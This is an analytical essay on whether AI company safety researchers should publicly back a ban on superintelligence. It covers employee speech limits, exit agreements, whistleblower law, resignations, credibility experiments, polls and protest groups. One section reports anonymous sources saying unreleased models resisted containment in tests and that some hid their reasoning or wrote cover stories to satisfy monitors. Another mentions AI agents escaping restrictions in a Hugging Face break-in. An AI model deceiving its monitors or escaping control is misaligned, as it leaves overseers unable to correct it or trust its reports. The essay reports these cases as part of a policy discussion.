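Supporters answered that an honest statement informs leaders even if no ban follows. A government that understood how worried the experts were might fund ways to verify a future agreement, watch foreign projects more closely or prepare emergency powers. The 2023 extinction statement contained no request for a particular policy, and people still cite it as evidence of what experts believe.

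This is a good answer, but it gives researchers a reason to state their beliefs accurately, including their doubts about whether a ban would work, rather than to campaign for one. It also applies to employees who oppose a ban, since a minister who hears only from supporters will misjudge opinion inside the companies.

#### What would it cost?

The fourth premise caused the sharpest disagreement. Some safety researchers believe they do the most good by persuading a few senior people to use a safer training method or delay a risky decision. If they embarrass the company in public, those people may start to see safety staff as troublemakers. An internal memo or a discussion on a company-wide channel could reach the same colleagues at less risk. Most safety researchers also have no public following.

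Supporters found this worrying in itself, because a company that would sideline a researcher for saying what Nobel laureates and its own executives have said may not listen to her when a decision really matters. Meanwhile, her reputation as a careful scientist helps the company look responsible, a form of safetywashing. Supporters also thought fear of punishment was often exaggerated, and that firing someone for honesty would make headlines and damage the company more than the original remark did.

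The sceptics reasonably replied to the first point that departments in a large company have different jobs. The press office exists to prevent bad publicity, so its warning is weak evidence of whether the head of engineering will accept a safety proposal. A researcher would learn more by challenging the warning and seeing what senior managers decided.

By September 2026, senior staff could say a good deal without obvious punishment. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Neither he nor Hubinger appears to have lost his position. Their cases are weak evidence of how companies would treat junior staff, who are easier to replace, or employees who called on governments to ban their company's work, which neither man had done. OpenAI's disputed dismissal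 of three safety employees that October probably made others more cautious.

Part of the risk of speaking publicly comes from doing it alone. Suppose that 100 employees of a company privately favour a ban, and each would say so only alongside at least 20 colleagues. Nobody goes first, so to each of them the others seem content. An organiser could solve this by collecting names in confidence and publishing them only once 21 people had signed. This would show how many employees want a ban, at much less risk to each, though it wouldn't make a ban any more feasible.

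Supporters also wanted the wider safety community to praise employees who speak out and to doubt the motives of those who stay silent. But some employees may stay silent because they disagree, rather than out of fear or ambition. This part of the proposal could also defeat its own purpose, because a politician would learn less from researchers' endorsement of a ban if they had to give it to keep their friends' respect.

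### What limits employees' speech

Large companies usually decide which employees may talk to journalists, and their press officers may ask to edit a podcast before its release. An employee who embarrasses the company may not get permission again. Giving interviews against instructions is much more serious than posting a blunt opinion online, and could get someone fired.

Companies also review research before publication. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former employee describes OpenAI's process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, and the former employee thought this affected which projects people were willing to take on. This is one anonymous account, but outsiders could not detect the effect it describes, because the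 missing papers would never have been written.

Confidentiality agreements mainly restrict which facts a researcher can disclose. She may be free to say she favours a ban but not to describe the unreleased model that persuaded her, so the public hears her conclusion without her evidence. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid criticism of the company, even if it is true and based on public information.

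Money is another constraint. Companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only after they have stayed for a set time. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Even vested shares in a private company may be impossible to sell unless the company arranges it, so former employees can depend on its goodwill for years. Anthropic's stock market listing should reduce this dependence, because its staff will eventually be able to sell their vested shares to anyone.

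#### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning its existence. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose vested shares that often made up most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

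Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back vested shares. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company and told them it would not cancel their vested shares.

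The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because employees only had to believe that it might. The secrecy could also mislead outsiders. Before May 2024, someone who noticed that former OpenAI staff rarely criticised the company could have concluded that they were satisfied.

#### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six did not give their names. They asked developers to commit to four things:

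1. Do not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that someone has already earned.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees discuss risks openly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

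This was a fairly specific request, and anyone with a copy of an employment contract could check whether a company had kept the first commitment. The fourth was the most demanding, because it would have let an employee decide that the company's procedures had failed and then reveal what she knew.

The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were legal. That summer, Anthropic said it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting the commission.

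#### Protections in force in 2026

Employees now have more legal protection, but only if they report certain things to certain people:

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | The attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can investigate |
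| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Current and former staff, and contractors | Violations of the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, United States | Employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Managers, federal agencies or Congress |

SB 53 does part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors every quarter. Safety employees can now report a danger even if it isn't illegal. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee can report that her company is lying about a model even if building the model is lawful.

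Its main weakness is that it defines who is covered too narrowly. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, rather than on safety, so he would probably have had to rely on older Californian law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a manager or the government. Neither law protects someone who posts a warning on social media. European law can protect people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, but it mostly helps those who work in Europe.

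Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would give AI workers federal protection for reporting dangers as well as crimes, but Congress has not passed it. Without such a law, an American employee who thinks a lawful project is too dangerous cannot safely tell reporters the details.

### Resignations that gave a reason

People who resign have less to lose than people who stay, and they can put their names to what they say. Their statements differ a good deal in how much anyone else can check:

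| Who left | Company and date | Reason given | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | He no longer trusted it to act responsibly as AI approached human level | The exit agreement he refused to sign |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had come second to products, and his team had struggled to get computing power | OpenAI's public promise of computing power for the team |
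| Steven Adler | OpenAI, announced January 2025 | The race was too risky | Very little, since this was a judgement about the whole industry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Both companies were racing to superintelligence despite the danger | His jobs, and whether colleagues shared his fears |

Leike's complaint was the easiest to investigate. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the team he co-led a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Reporters could ask others whether the team had received it, and several people told them it had not. Leike's resignation was useful because, like a good outside critic, he drew attention to a public promise.

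Coxon's statement was much broader. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely feared it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also reports his claim that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". Hubinger's reply confirms that at least one senior person there took extinction seriously, though his estimate, above 10% within a decade, is compatible with thinking that extinction probably won't happen. Outsiders can't check what Coxon's other colleagues told him, and he had worked with them for only four months.

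He told interviewers that current models posed no risk of extinction and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that pressure to race would eventually force companies to skip steps. His candor makes him more credible, but he was reporting a prediction and a mood rather than misconduct. A reader could accept every fact in his account and still disagree that either company was acting irresponsibly.

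Giving up the shares is reasonable evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that he still held OpenAI stock, so he had not cut his financial ties to the industry.

Coxon ended by asking researchers at other laboratories whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions" (Khaleej Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He had also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but he did not say what his fellow researchers should ask for, or from whom.

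### The November 2026 report of staff doubts

Eleven weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported more specific concerns from more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and some models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

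Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also a debate about keeping the best models for internal use, which would protect the public from misuse by customers but not from a model that escaped during training or while working for its developer. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

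One of the article's headlines called the models too powerful to "ever" release, but some of the sources thought the problems could be fixed. It also isn't clear how many employees "many" means. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn that July. Two dozen well-placed people could still describe the mood among senior researchers accurately, but readers have to trust the reporter's judgement about who they were and what they had seen.

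Anonymity made the report more informative but harder to check. Coxon expressed general fears under his own name and revealed no confidential test results. The November sources described how unreleased models behaved, which they probably could not have done under their own names without risking their jobs or a lawsuit. But outsiders would not know if one of them was exaggerating, or had lost an internal argument and wanted to win it in public.

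Six days later, Amodei announced the delays at Anthropic, giving part of the report a named source. VandeHei and Allen treat the announcement as partial confirmation. It confirms that Anthropic's leaders thought safeguards needed to catch up, but not that any model had been impossible to contain or that employees were right to fear that executives would put profit first. Delaying a release at the company's own expense is some evidence against that fear.

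An outside evaluator with enough access could settle several of these questions by comparing the models' reasoning with their actions and counting how often the company's monitors missed a deception. METR's agreement with Anthropic might allow this, but none of OpenAI's four assessors has terms as generous.

Congress could also question the employees directly. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". A committee could subpoena them, which would generally override a private confidentiality agreement, and hear sensitive details in a closed session. Witnesses would have to testify under oath and answer questions about what they had seen themselves. The committee could then ask the companies for the test records and compare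 them with the testimony.

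## Credibility and public support: what experiments and polls show

Some company researchers who favour a ban keep quiet to save their credibility for proposals that might pass. Others think governments won't act until the public is worried, so staying quiet does more harm than speaking out. Both groups are guessing how people would react. Surveys and experiments can test some of these guesses, but they measure three different things: whether people trust the speaker, whether a message worries them, and whether they back a policy.

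Trust in the speaker, belief in the warning and support for a policy don't always go together. A voter can distrust AI executives and dismiss the risk of extinction but still want a government agency to test models before release. Another voter may fully believe a warning but oppose a ban because she thinks China would ignore it.

### How Americans see AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how a national panel of US adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists, and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit. The panel rated AI scientists worst overall. The difference came mainly from one part of the prudence score, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

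Public views of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more common in daily life, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. People's politics predicted their views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists. Dror Walter, the lead author, concluded that AI had not become a partisan subject in the United States, "at least not yet".

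The study did not ask about safety researchers separately, and "AI scientists" covers both the people who build models and the people who warn about them. A safety researcher who talks about unintended consequences agrees with the public's main complaint, which might make her more credible. But listeners might also blame her for those consequences, especially if a developer pays her salary.

In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The most trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one person in five trusted nobody. People who knew least about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. These answers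 are compatible with the Annenberg results, since someone can think AI scientists are reckless as a group and still trust a professor more than a chief executive. They also suggest that a researcher's employer affects how much people trust her, though the poll did not test this by attributing the same statement to speakers with different employers.

### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

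In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested what happens to a scientist's reputation when she asks for something, which neither survey shows. They published the results in 2017. As one of them explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts.

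The researchers wrote six versions of the post. In three, Wilson reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, or discussed the pros and cons of different policies. In the other three, he called for action on climate change in general, for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations, or for more nuclear power stations. Only the nuclear post lowered his credibility. The other five did not harm his reputation or that of his colleagues.

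The results don't support the lesson drawn in the publisher's press release, which appears in PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), that people object when a scientist endorses a specific position but not when he speaks generally. Wilson endorsed a specific policy in two posts, and one of them did no detectable harm. According to the release, nuclear power was also the more controversial proposal, so controversy could explain the result better than specificity. An experiment with only two policies can't separate these explanations.

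Wilson's general call is also a poor match for a broad demand about AI. Asking for "action on climate change" resembles the 2023 extinction statement, which almost anyone could accept, not a call to ban superintelligence, which would stop several companies' main projects. Kotcher's team did not test a climate equivalent of a ban, such as an immediate end to oil drilling. The experiment therefore gives some reassurance to a researcher who makes a moderate, specific request, but provides little evidence about one who calls for a ban.

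The finding of "no harm" is also limited. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, about 200 people read each post. A comparison between two groups of that size would miss a real drop of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much ratings vary) about half the time. Participants also saw only one post, whereas a well-known campaigner may make the same demand for years. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned colleagues not to treat it as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

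#### Political posts

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) reached a gloomier conclusion. They first examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. About 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

The three economists then showed a representative sample of 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics, with posts based on real ones. The profiles varied in political leaning, seniority, university, field and gender. Participants rated each academic's credibility from 1 to 10, and how willing they would be to read an opinion piece by that person. Compared with a politically neutral academic, the others did worse:

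| Academic's posts | Change in credibility | Change in willingness to read |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people produced the same average pattern, but Democrats and Republicans responded very differently. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic academics about equally and Republican ones lower. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican academics and had somewhat less confidence in the most conservative ones. Much of the penalty therefore came from people who disagreed with the academic's politics.

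Alabrese and colleagues contrast their findings with Kotcher's, which they say showed minimal effects except for nuclear power. But the two experiments tested different things. Wilson expressed a view about policy in his own field, while the academics on Twitter revealed which party they probably supported. A further experiment, in which all the academics were economists, separated these two signals. Republicans found economists less credible when they shared research that conflicted with Republicans' politics, and less credible still if the economists also seemed left-wing. So a scientist who posts research on a divisive subject can lose some of her audience, and more of it if she also seems to support the other side.

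The team also surveyed 128 scientists, who predicted a larger penalty than the experiment found. Many said they hesitated to share political views online. Company safety researchers who fear for their reputations may also be overestimating the penalty, though the scientists were predicting the public's reaction, not an employer's.

#### What doesn't carry over to AI

For AI, a researcher's risk of looking partisan depends partly on which request she supports. Endorsing a bill might reveal how she votes if all its sponsors belong to one party, but endorsing independent audits does not. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, so supporting it in 2026 was probably only weak evidence of how a researcher votes. This could change now that Democrats control the next Congress and a Republican president opposes binding rules.

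Other differences make the older experiments hard to apply. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that create the danger they describe, and own shares in them, whereas people don't generally suspect climate scientists of profiting from carbon dioxide. Some people may believe the researchers' warnings more because they go against the researchers' interests, while others may see them as advertising. AI scientists also start with a worse reputation than climate scientists. Finally, experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, while the effects of burning coal are well established, so a listener who doubts the claim may trust the speaker less even before hearing any request.

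A safety researcher who stays quiet may care most about how a few senior colleagues, officials or congressional staff see her. Alabrese's team tested one professional audience, 135 journalists. They rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic academics 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could be due to chance. Officials and company managers might react differently from journalists or the public.

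A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe a fictional AI safety researcher to participants, varying whether she publishes a test result, asks for compulsory audits, calls for a six-month pause or calls for a ban. They would need about 400 people per version for a good chance of detecting a drop in her credibility of a fifth of a standard deviation. They could also vary her employer to see whether working for a developer makes a call for a ban more or less convincing.

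### Which warnings move people

In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about the risks of AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the message most likely to make them act and the one least likely to, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

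Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of the six themes.

This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't give everything a high mark, but it can't show how well any of them works. The study had no group that read nothing and did not measure whether anyone acted, so all of the messages might persuade many people to sign a petition, or hardly any. A message can also worry people without being the one they would act on. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did raise people's estimates of the danger.

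The small number of messages is a bigger weakness than the number of participants. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could sharply lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, which would have scored about zero, the middle of the scale, without a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Extinction might also have scored better with different messages, though it did poorly with nearly every group.

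Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond most to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI warnings. They were also making a case for building public pressure around everyday harms. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They hope that anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could produce testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that it might produce only age limits for chatbots.

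#### Focus groups before and after Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a real example of AI agents escaping their restrictions, which they had lacked in 2025. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the firm Engagious held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

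In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and talk of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

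Participants in the first round supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- Developers report worrying incidents.
- Companies keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens have more say over data centres.

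Conservatives were also more receptive to particular measures than to the idea of "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that officials would enforce them competently. The conservatives' response fits the view that people may support a specific request even if they reject both the general principle and the fear behind it.

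The evidence is thin, though. Engagious does not give the number of participants or name a sponsor in its summary. Focus groups are usually small, and people in them influence one another. The firm also changed several things between the rounds, including adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the difference in results. Engagious also wrote the opposing script whose arguments it found weak, so that finding is little evidence of how a skilled opponent would do.

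### Polls on pauses, testing and off switches

Polls use larger samples, but a small change in a question's wording can affect the results as much as its subject does. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities had tried to put less pressure on people to agree. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000, and added that other leaders disagreed.

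Three later polls cover the period before the Hugging Face break-in. Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute took place in the autumn of 2025, shortly before the institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports answers from 1,007 likely voters in June. Their main results were:

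| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pause some AI research | 51% | 25% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Regulate AI through a federal agency, as with medicines | 70% | 21% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Pause at once until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds | Not given |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Develop advanced AI slowly under heavy regulation | Nearly three-quarters | Not given |
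| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 8% say too much |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Compulsory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban more powerful AI, if the alternative is no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban more powerful AI, if the alternative is safety standards | 21% | 66% |

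In both of the first two polls, regulation was more popular than a pause, by 19 points in 2023 and by roughly 10 in 2025. But a majority also supported a pause in both polls, and a campaigner could accurately say so. Majorities could support both policies because people answered each question separately and could say yes to everything. In the 2025 poll, regulating AI "like software" was among the three most popular approaches and a pause was not, although many people must have supported both.

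In the last two rows of the table, people had to choose one option. The AI Policy Institute offered a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation. The institute infers that people were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry, which seems right. A politician who hears only that 63% of voters would choose a ban could badly overestimate how many would still want one after Congress passed a testing law.

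However, the institute made the standards option very attractive. It said companies would have to build in guardrails to prevent AI from being used to make biological weapons or from evading human control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that much more capable systems would stay under human control. Someone who took the description literally could think the standards would make people as safe as a ban would, without the same sacrifice. The result might be closer if people first read that the standards could fail.

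#### How far wording moves the result

The institute asked voters about federal oversight in eight ways and found between 59% and 78% support. Support was highest when voters chose between mandatory standards and no regulation. It was lower when the alternative was a milder form of oversight. 65% preferred required government review to voluntary review, and 62% preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. When asked about single proposals, 71% supported "mandatory pre-release safety testing", but 59% supported federal national-security testing.

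These eight questions were about somewhat different policies, so the 19-point range isn't purely an effect of wording. A pair of questions on local data centres allows a cleaner comparison, because the institute described the ban in identical words both times. When the alternative was a data centre with no special AI rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% did when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. Changing only the alternative therefore also made a 19-point difference.

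Question format also affects measured support. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is close to a conditional ban, yet only 21% chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was standards. Part of the gap comes from the different thresholds, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But people also tend to agree with a reasonable statement when nobody mentions its drawbacks. The question about an off switch, which 86% supported, also mentioned no drawbacks, and it left unclear whether the switch would cut power to a data centre, withdraw a model from customers or do something else.

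Questions about liability would be especially useful, because making developers pay for harm has an obvious cost. The June poll came closest with its no-regulation option, which left users responsible for illegal activity. Only 8% chose it over mandatory standards, but this doesn't show how many people would let victims sue the developer.

#### Sponsors, samples and strength of feeling

The sponsors' views do not seem to explain the general result, even though the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban and the AI Policy Institute argues for government action on AI. The Annenberg researchers, who have no such campaign, found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called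 it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

Sponsors may have more influence over support for a particular measure. Before answering the policy questions in the 2025 poll, participants read that AI far better than humans might follow human-level AI within months or weeks, and rated a list of AI's benefits and risks, including extinction. People who hadn't just thought about these possibilities might have been less supportive of an immediate pause.

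Broad support can also be shallow. In 2023, 72% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A legislator may ignore a 70% majority if few of those voters would change their vote over the issue. Opinion may have hardened since the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation drew far more attention to AI risk.

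#### Do people need to fear catastrophe first?

Rethink Priorities also found that people who worried more about AI, or thought it more likely to cause extinction within 50 years, were more likely to support a pause. The links between these beliefs and support for regulation by a federal agency were weaker and might have been due to chance. The 2026 focus groups fit this pattern, since their members supported testing and incident reports without expecting a catastrophe.

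If this is right, a researcher who asks for testing has less persuading to do than one who asks for a pause. She can win support from people who care about jobs, children or fraud without mentioning extinction. But voters who back testing for these reasons may be satisfied with tests for bias or harmful advice, and not notice if a law leaves out loss of control. The evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of correlations from 2023 and a handful of conversations.

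### Making people choose between goals

Most of these questions let people ask for safety without giving anything up, but some pollsters include a tradeoff. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). However, a single question tests only one tradeoff, described in one way.

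Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more flexible method, a conjoint experiment, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose was to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation;
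- its authors were governments or technology firms;
- it applied nationally or internationally.

A computer set the features at random, so someone might have to choose between a safety rule written by technology firms and an innovation rule written by governments. The randomization let the researchers measure how much each feature changed people's choices, separately from the other two.

Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. This figure understates the preference for safety, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. A rough calculation that leaves out those pairs suggests that people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time, a clear majority but far below the 86% who want an off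 switch.

The participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. As in the ordinary polls, people approved of everything when they could. Their choices showed their priorities more clearly than the ratings did.

The experiment also shows that American results apply only partly to other countries. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to rule out chance. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference, although any pause on frontier AI would most need to include these two countries.

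Americans' views on this point depend heavily on the question asked. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that Americans preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to other ways of governing AI, even though they considered American dominance very important. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% supported coordinating standards with allies. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. An American politician could probably defend a treaty to voters like them more easily as a limit on China than as international cooperation for its own sake.

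People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, gave safety more priority over innovation. Warnings might therefore strengthen support for safety rules if they change these beliefs, though the experiment did not vary what people believed. Left-right ideology made little difference. Well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs gave safety less priority. This may matter because officials and legislators usually come from this group.

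Lundgren and Tallberg kept the options simple so that people could compare them, but this limits what their results can show about pauses. Every proposal was a form of regulation, and none would have stopped AI development. Giving up "innovation" is also more abstract than getting a medicine five years late or losing a job at a local data centre. A later version could add a pause and a ban, each with concrete losses like these, to measure how many people still want to stop AI development when testing is also available and both options involve losses.

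## Protest and mass campaigning beside expert work

Since 2023, several groups have tried to turn the public unease shown in polls into pressure on legislators and companies. Most want a pause or a ban, and some have researchers among their leaders.

### The campaign groups

Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI. The table also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stop the AI Race, which organised several of the 2026 marches.

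| Group | What it wants | How it campaigns | Researchers among its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems | Local groups, lawful demonstrations, letters from politicians | Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch while doing a PhD at Oxford |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on human-level AI | Civil disobedience, such as blocking doors | Neither founder |
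| ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence | Advertising and lobbying legislators | Connor Leahy, its US director since 2026 |
| MIRI | An international treaty against superintelligence | Books and draft agreements | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |
| Stop the AI Race | A treaty to pause more powerful models | Marches on developers' offices | Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who used to be an AI researcher |

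PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in May 2023, doesn't allow its members to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use illegal tactics, so they founded Stop AI in 2024. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group is hostile to much of the safety field. One member shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, and another interrupted a conference of effective altruists to abuse the speaker and the audience. ControlAI campaigns without holding demonstrations. It hired a blimp to fly over Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and later persuaded members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk.

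A group with a broad slogan can still make precise requests, as PauseAI did in the parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind. In May 2026, MIRI proposed an agreement modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*. Diplomats can debate a draft treaty clause by clause, which they can't do with a slogan.

### From hunger strikes to marches

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike near the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately. Days after he started, Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that both men got press coverage but neither company responded.

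Trazzi's fast lasted a week. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that he thought pressing a company meant coming back every day and "actually being annoying". This worked fairly well as a way to get attention, but Reichstadter's strike, as a request to Anthropic, had the usual drawback of asking one company to stop alone.

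The campaigns of 2026 relied more on crowds:

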